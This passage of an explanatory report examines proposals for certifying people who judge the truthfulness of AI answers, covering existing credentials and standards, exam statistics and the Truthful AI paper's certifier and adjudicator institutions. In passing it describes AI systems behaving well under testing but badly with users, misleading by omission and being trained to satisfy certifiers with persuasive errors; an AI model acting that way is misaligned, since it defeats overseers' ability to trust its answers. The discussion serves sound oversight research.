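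If an exam board finds a bad marker before it publishes the results, it can have someone else mark the scripts again. An AI company may lack that remedy, because if it has already trained a model on a bad rater's judgments, deleting them won't undo what the model learned.

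## Proposals for certifying evaluators of AI truthfulness

A certificate could give an AI company evidence about a rater before it uses the rater's judgments. But no recognised certificate for judging the accuracy of AI answers appears to exist. The closest match is the Certified AI Training Fundamentals exam from aitrainer.work, a job site for people who train AI models. Candidates decide whether an AI answer follows the instructions, or choose the better of two answers. The exam has 24 questions on at least five topics, including factual accuracy, so probably only about five questions test it. The job site also has a reason to make its users look qualified.

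### Certificates for auditors, companies and chatbots

Several organisations certify people who audit AI systems or oversee their use. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, introduced an AI audit credential for qualified auditors in 2025. Its exam covers governance and risk, AI operations and audit techniques. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers a certificate in AI governance. Someone with either credential might be good at finding out whether a company tests its raters and records their mistakes, but neither credential shows that its holder can judge whether AI answers are true.

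ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, deals less directly with individual evaluators. It sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, the policies and procedures companies use to control their AI. These bodies must show that their auditors understand AI. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers the management systems themselves. A company could meet that standard even if its chatbot gave many wrong answers, provided it had sound procedures for finding and handling them.

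In October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI) began offering independent tests of chatbots and other finished applications built on language models, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The tests can measure whether answers are correct and factually consistent, and they cover the effects of the customer's own data, prompts and safeguards. They don't certify the people who decide which answers are correct.

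Reuters reported in December 2026 that six US companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until the end of January, so some auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditors will also work under the same arrangement as those in Gujarat who reported false readings.

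### The UK's plan for an assurance profession

Britain has the most developed plan for certifying individuals. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) aims to create a profession of AI assurance, the work of measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. The government found that the quality of existing certificates was hard to judge, and that none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

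The government considered certifying people, certifying processes such as bias audits, and accrediting firms. It chose to start with people. Many of the standards for AI processes are new, and certifying a process could suggest that experts agree on it when they don't. Certification can also make firms reluctant to change a method that needs improving. The government was also concerned about cost and delay. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval took an average of six months to a year, and many firms stayed out because of the expense.

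The doubts about agreement on good practice also apply to certifying people, because examiners can't mark candidates on it until somebody has defined it. The UK government accepted that setting up a regulated professional body might be premature. It planned to begin with a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a survey of the information assurance firms need from their clients. A certificate or register would come later, probably starting with AI auditors.

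Research by the British government and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, suggests what an auditor's exam might cover. Auditors need to know about risks, regulation, the sector they work in and the wider effects of AI on society, and those in technical roles need a deeper understanding of the systems. This is much broader than checking facts, and a specialist in employment law could audit hiring software very well without ever having judged a chatbot's answer.

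In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to do this work, led by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. Its members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, and its initial term is one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists its tasks for that year as the code, the skills framework and the information survey.

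Progress has been slow. When the trade association techUK announced a progress meeting for September 2026 in *One year on*, it still listed the lack of an agreed competency framework among the sector's problems. By 1 December, delivery of the government's plan was "well underway", according to techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*. The consortium doesn't appear to have issued a professional certificate yet.

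BCS has useful experience, but it also has an interest in the outcome. It had called for a register of AI assurance professionals before it took charge of the consortium. It also offers a certificate in building AI ethically, and could gain if the future scheme requires similar qualifications.

### What ISO/IEC 17024 would require of a medical certifier

ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people, has rules about conflicts of interest. Nobody seems to have applied it to judges of AI answers, but its 2012 edition gives a good idea of what a serious scheme would involve, such as one for certifying people who check AI answers to medical questions.

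A certifier would first have to analyse the evaluator's job and list the skills it requires. These might include finding the official dose of a drug, noticing a missing warning, and recognising when the evidence doesn't settle a question. The certifier would also have to decide whether an entirely true answer passes if it omits a dangerous drug interaction. Otherwise its examiners would have the same disagreement as Tallam's two reviewers.

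The exam has to measure those skills fairly, and different versions of it have to be equally hard. The certifier must also keep collecting evidence that the results are valid and reliable. For medical evaluators, the best evidence would come from having outside experts recheck a random sample of each evaluator's later judgments. If people with high exam scores made no fewer mistakes than those with lower scores, the exam would need replacing. A medical licence could be an entry requirement, but it couldn't replace the exam, because the eight clinicians who sorted heart patients by risk varied widely in accuracy.

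Under the standard, the certifier must identify threats to its impartiality, including those from its funding, and act on them. An AI company that pays its raters' exam fees would like them to pass, and a certifier that earns a fee for each candidate will attract more business if its exam is easy.

An organisation may both train and certify people, but the standard treats this as a threat to impartiality. The organisation can't require its own course if an equivalent exists, or suggest that taking it gives candidates an advantage. A teacher must normally wait two years before examining a former student, and nobody who trained or examined a candidate may make the final decision on certifying them. Shanghai's AI association, which seems to help train the people it examines, would have to show that it keeps these roles separate to meet the standard.

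Certificates also have to expire or come up for renewal at intervals the certifier can justify. AI models may change faster than medical guidelines do. Since the evaluators in Wen's experiments missed more errors after the model was trained, a short retest on new AI answers could be more useful than a course on new guidelines.

A candidate must be able to appeal to people who took no part in the original decision. For example, a candidate might fail for rejecting a dose that the drug regulator withdrew a month earlier but the answer key still lists as correct. A successful appeal would change the candidate's result, and the certifier could then correct the key and re-mark everyone who had the same question.

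An accreditor would check that the certifier has these procedures and that they work. It wouldn't normally recheck every dose in the answer key, so a wrong answer could remain there after accreditation until a candidate or an expert noticed it.

### How many questions the exam needs

To show with 95% confidence that an evaluator is at least 95% accurate, a certifier would need them to correctly answer all 59 questions on a test with known answers. Someone who is right 95% of the time has a 5.1% chance (0.95^58) of answering 58 questions without an error and a 4.8% chance (0.95^59) of answering 59. Anyone less accurate has an even smaller chance, so fewer than one in 20 of them would pass.

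The calculation assumes that the questions are a random sample from a large pool, that the candidate can't know them in advance, and that only one attempt is allowed. If candidates may try three times with fresh questions, someone who is right 95% of the time has about a 14% chance of passing.

A perfect score is hard to achieve, even for a very good evaluator. The certifier can allow some errors and keep the same guarantee by making the exam longer.

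| Errors allowed | Questions needed | Chance that an evaluator who is right 99% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

Nearly half of these excellent candidates would fail the shortest exam. Almost all of them would pass the longest, but it needs three times as many questions with trustworthy answers.

Passing a short test with a 95% pass mark is much weaker evidence. Someone who is right only 90% of the time has about a 39% chance of answering at least 19 of 20 questions correctly. Even a perfect score on the job site's 24-question exam would show only that a candidate was at least 88% accurate on its mix of topics. Five correct answers about factual accuracy would show only that the candidate was at least 55% accurate on such questions.

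The guarantee also covers only the kind of question in the pool. Someone who correctly judges 59 answers about common drug doses may still be poor at judging answers about rare cancers. A certifier that wanted the same evidence for each of five medical fields would need 295 questions.

The test also needs enough right answers and enough wrong ones. If only six of the 59 answers are wrong, a perfect score shows that the candidate catches at least about 61% of wrong answers. To show that they catch at least 95%, the candidate must correctly judge 59 wrong answers. Correctly judging another 59 right answers would show that they don't reject good answers too often.

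An exam that demands almost perfect answers needs an almost perfect answer key. If 2% of the keys in the pool are wrong, an evaluator who never makes a mistake has only about a 30% chance of getting 59 questions that all have correct keys. Otherwise, only people who share the key's mistake or guess what the examiners want can pass. The 181-question exam is more lenient and would pass the perfect evaluator about 70% of the time. HLE's wrong reference answers suggest that a 2% error rate would be good for difficult scientific questions.

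### The institutions proposed in *Truthful AI*

A certifier of evaluators would need a way to decide what belongs in the answer key. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) contains the fullest proposal for institutions that could do this. It mainly covers certifying AI systems, but the institutions it proposes depend on evaluators and would face most of the same problems.

"Truthful AI: Developing and Governing AI That Does Not Lie" proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Evaluators would first decide how likely a statement is to be false, using everything now known. They would then ask whether an AI system of the time could have known better, for example by looking at what similar systems would have said. In one of the paper's examples, a sales assistant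 claims that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light when they block only one type. If nearly all similar systems would have described the hats more accurately, the claim was negligent. This comparison fails if all the systems have the same incentive to exaggerate, so the evaluators might have to build their own system for comparison.

Two kinds of institution would apply the standard. A certifier would test an AI system before its release, and an adjudicator would investigate statements that people challenged afterwards. The certifier needs thorough access to the system and a way to ensure that the company releases the tested version. The adjudicator needs a record of what the system said and in what context. Evans and colleagues suggest using both, because a system might behave well during testing and badly with real users. They would also welcome outside groups that try to provoke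 false answers, as NewsGuard does.

Certifying an AI system becomes statistically harder as the system improves. To show with 95% confidence that a system makes fewer than one negligent falsehood in 1,000 answers, the certifier needs about 3,000 answers with no negligent falsehoods. If the evaluators wrongly flag 1% of good answers, they will raise about 30 false alarms in that sample. Someone then has to examine all 30 carefully, or a system that made no mistakes would fail.

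For this reason the paper proposes several levels of checking. Cheap public software could check any statement that seemed mildly suspicious. If the software's prediction was very uncertain, or if someone was willing to pay, the case would go to a more thorough procedure. At the highest level, expert panels or juries of ordinary people would have time to study the question and would publish a detailed report. Developers would train the software to predict what the most thorough investigation would conclude. If people trusted the investigations, and the software predicted their conclusions well, they would have reason to trust the software too.

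Software can be confident and wrong, so an adjudicator that sees only the uncertain cases can miss mistakes. It could guard against this by also investigating a random sample of the confident verdicts. If it investigated 100 and found no mistakes, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the confident verdicts were wrong.

Evans and colleagues also want some evaluators to decide what a statement means before others decide whether it is true. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" refers to height and false if it refers to volume. Evaluators could weight each reading by how likely a listener is to understand the sentence that way. If 80% of listeners would think of height, the sentence would score 0.8 for accuracy. Settling the meaning first would have helped Tallam's reviewers, because judges who start from the same reading should agree more often,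 and when they do disagree, it will be easier to see why.

In at least some cases, the evaluators would publish their reasoning in detail. The system's makers could submit evidence in its defence. Many verdicts would be provisional, and the evaluators would keep reviewing them even if nobody made the same claim again. If a statement later turned out to be true, they could cancel the penalty.

### Evaluators who know less than the AI

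Evans and colleagues argue that evaluators should understand any important topic at least as well as the system they are judging. Suppose an AI system makes a true medical claim that no evaluator can verify. Penalising the claim would deprive patients of accurate information, while accepting it on trust could lead evaluators to accept false claims on that topic too.

In 2021 this was mostly a future problem, because groups of human experts could still outperform AI on almost all questions. That may no longer be true. OpenAI now reports that its models beat doctors on its clinical benchmark, even when the doctors have unlimited time. But checking a claim is often easier than discovering it. A pharmacist who could not have written a model's summary of 40 drug trials may still be able to check its numbers against the trials.

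Where even checking is too hard, the paper suggests that certifiers could examine how developers trained a system, or use AI systems they already trust to judge the others. Evaluators would then work with AI help, so their exam should include it, with some wrong AI verdicts like those that misled crowd workers in the DeepMind experiments.

This solution also just moves the regress back one step, because somebody has to establish that the trusted AI deserves trust. Evans and colleagues warn that it is very unclear whether a system that answers truthfully where people can check will also do so where they can't.

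### How a judge of truth could fail

The paper describes two ways such institutions could do serious harm. People who want particular verdicts could capture the institutions, or the institutions could ossify, as old judgments gradually become official truth. The two can reinforce each other. A government might appoint sympathetic judges who issue biased verdicts, and later judges might treat those verdicts as precedents or rely on AI systems that the biased judges had approved. The errors could then last long after the original judges had gone.

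Certifying evaluators could make ossification worse. If a certifier builds its gold questions from past verdicts and some of those verdicts are false, the people who would have overturned them are more likely to fail the exam. An honest certifier could do this by accident, and its statistics might not reveal the problem.

Evans and colleagues recommend that verdicts rest ultimately on outside evidence instead of precedent. They would also let AI systems express almost any view, as long as the systems stated how uncertain or unusual it was. A system could even say that the official adjudicator would probably judge its next statement false. A ban on expressing certain opinions, even with caveats, would be a warning sign. China's annotation standard, which requires annotators to reject content that harms the state's image, would fail this test.

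The paper leaves open how many institutions there should be. A single body gives consistent verdicts, but anyone who captures it controls all of them. Having several bodies makes it harder to control every verdict, but increases the risk that at least one body is captured. If each body independently has a 10% chance of capture, relying on one means a 10% chance that every verdict comes from a captured body. With five, there is a 41% chance that at least one is captured, but less than a 1% chance that most of them are.

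Having five bodies is thus much safer if people can compare their verdicts, or if a system needs approval from most of them. It may be no safer if one certificate is enough and the developer can choose who grants it. Developers would then have a reason to pick the most lenient certifier, even if nobody had captured it. Random assignment, which worked for pollution auditors, would prevent this. The assumption that the five bodies are independent is also optimistic, because a government or a very large customer could pressure all of them at once.

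The third option is a decentralised system, such as Wikipedia or a prediction market, where people bet on what will turn out to be true. Evans and colleagues think these systems might be harder to capture because they rely on many people who live in different places and are hard to identify. Critics object that people also accuse Wikipedia of political bias, and that prediction markets work best when events settle the bets fairly soon. A market can settle bets on next month's inflation but has no obvious way to settle a bet on whether a historical event was unjust.

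Capture is also a matter of degree. Most questions people ask an AI system have nothing to do with party politics, and a body with a biased view of the minimum wage may still be reliable on chemistry. This is a good reason not to reject every imperfect judge, though a weaker one if the biased verdicts are the ones that affect elections. Outsiders could measure the damage by counting the biased verdicts in each subject.

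### Truthful or merely credible

Some critics think the proposal promises more than it could deliver, even without capture. A certifier can only compare an AI system's statements with its own best judgment of the truth, so it certifies credibility, meaning that the system rarely says anything the certifier would call a serious falsehood. Developers who train a system to pass will be training it to satisfy the certifier, which carries the risk of persuasive errors that Wen's experiments showed.

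The proposal doesn't assume that evaluators would be infallible. It defines the offence in terms of what is likely to be false, and it includes provisional verdicts because some verdicts will be wrong. The criticism is more that a label such as "certified truthful" encourages the public to trust a system further than the test can justify.

A system can also mislead people without making a false statement. If a user mentions taking a blood thinner and asks about a painkiller, the system might describe the painkiller's benefits accurately but leave out the danger of combining the two drugs. If certifiers punish only falsehoods, a system with a reason to manipulate people may mislead by omission more often. Caveats can mislead too, because people who hear a very knowledgeable system say it has "no idea" may conclude that the evidence is weak when it is strong.

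The paper's partial solution is to ask the system follow-up questions, such as whether its earlier answer was misleading. Certifiers could use software to ask these questions on a large scale, and require that a system never lie to defend an earlier mistake. This could work reasonably well for a narrow medical certificate, since pharmacists can list the omissions that matter most. It is less promising for a general chatbot, because few users will think to ask about a danger they don't know about, and nobody can list every omission that might matter to some user.

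Penalties raise a similar disagreement. Under the proposal, they would depend on how false a statement is, because tracing the harm it caused is slow and expensive. But more obvious falsehoods are sometimes less dangerous. For example, a patient may reject a dose 1,000 times the correct one but take a dose that is only double. The certifier could reduce this problem by giving extra weight to the errors people are least likely to notice, but it would have to run experiments to identify them.

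The distinction between truthfulness and credibility also applies to human evaluators, because an exam measures how well their answers match its answer key. A certificate should therefore name the source of the key. One reading "checks drug doses against official prescribing information, tested in 2026" would be less impressive than one reading "truth evaluator", but employers would know what the holder had been tested on.

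### Trusted certificates and official errors

Certification could also do harm if it succeeds in making people trust AI more. In *AMA on Truthful AI*, a public question session held in October 2021, a reader asked the authors whether politicians and executives inspired by their paper might increase the pressure on AI systems to believe or repeat false things, and how to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of greater trust in AI. People may learn to distrust uncertified chatbots that talk a lot of nonsense, but they may believe an official error when a certified chatbot repeats it, because of the certificate.

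The authors replied that people wouldn't necessarily learn to distrust uncertified systems. A chatbot that constantly made blatant mistakes wouldn't be very useful, so companies would make theirs fairly reliable on uncontroversial subjects. People might then trust its other answers too, especially if it wrote well and adapted its style to them. Human charlatans keep devoted followers despite saying many false things, and an AI system could experiment far more. The authors also thought some regulation was likely whether or not anyone wrote about truthfulness, so it was better to study the options early.

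Later evidence supports the authors on trust. Rathi and colleagues found that people relied too much on confident AI replies in every language tested, without any certificate to encourage them. The argument about regulation is weaker, because even if some rules are coming, rules about truth may not be better than rules about, for example, fraud or disclosure. The reader who pressed the authors on this thought their approach might be somewhat better than the default, but not very different. The authors had no specific regulation they were ready to promote.

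Neither reply deals fully with errors that spread through certification. Suppose ten chatbots each get 5% of questions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. A user who asks two of them will usually notice a mistake because their answers will differ. If all ten have to match the same certifier's answer key, they will repeat its errors, and asking more of them will only make the user more confident in the wrong answer. Having several certifiers would help if they researched their answer keys independently.

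Public pressure could keep such an error in place. A company whose chatbot correctly contradicts a belief that nearly everyone cherishes will face complaints from its customers, and so will a certifier that supports the company. If the certifier published its reasoning, a minority could show where it went wrong, but the certifier could still ignore them.

Evans and colleagues would begin with experiments in a narrow field, which would limit the damage from a certifier's mistakes. If the answer key used to certify evaluators of drug-dose answers turned out to contain errors, the certifier could correct it, retest the evaluators and recheck their recent work. An official judge of everything AI systems say would find it much harder even to discover its errors, because the systems and evaluators it had approved would keep agreeing with it.
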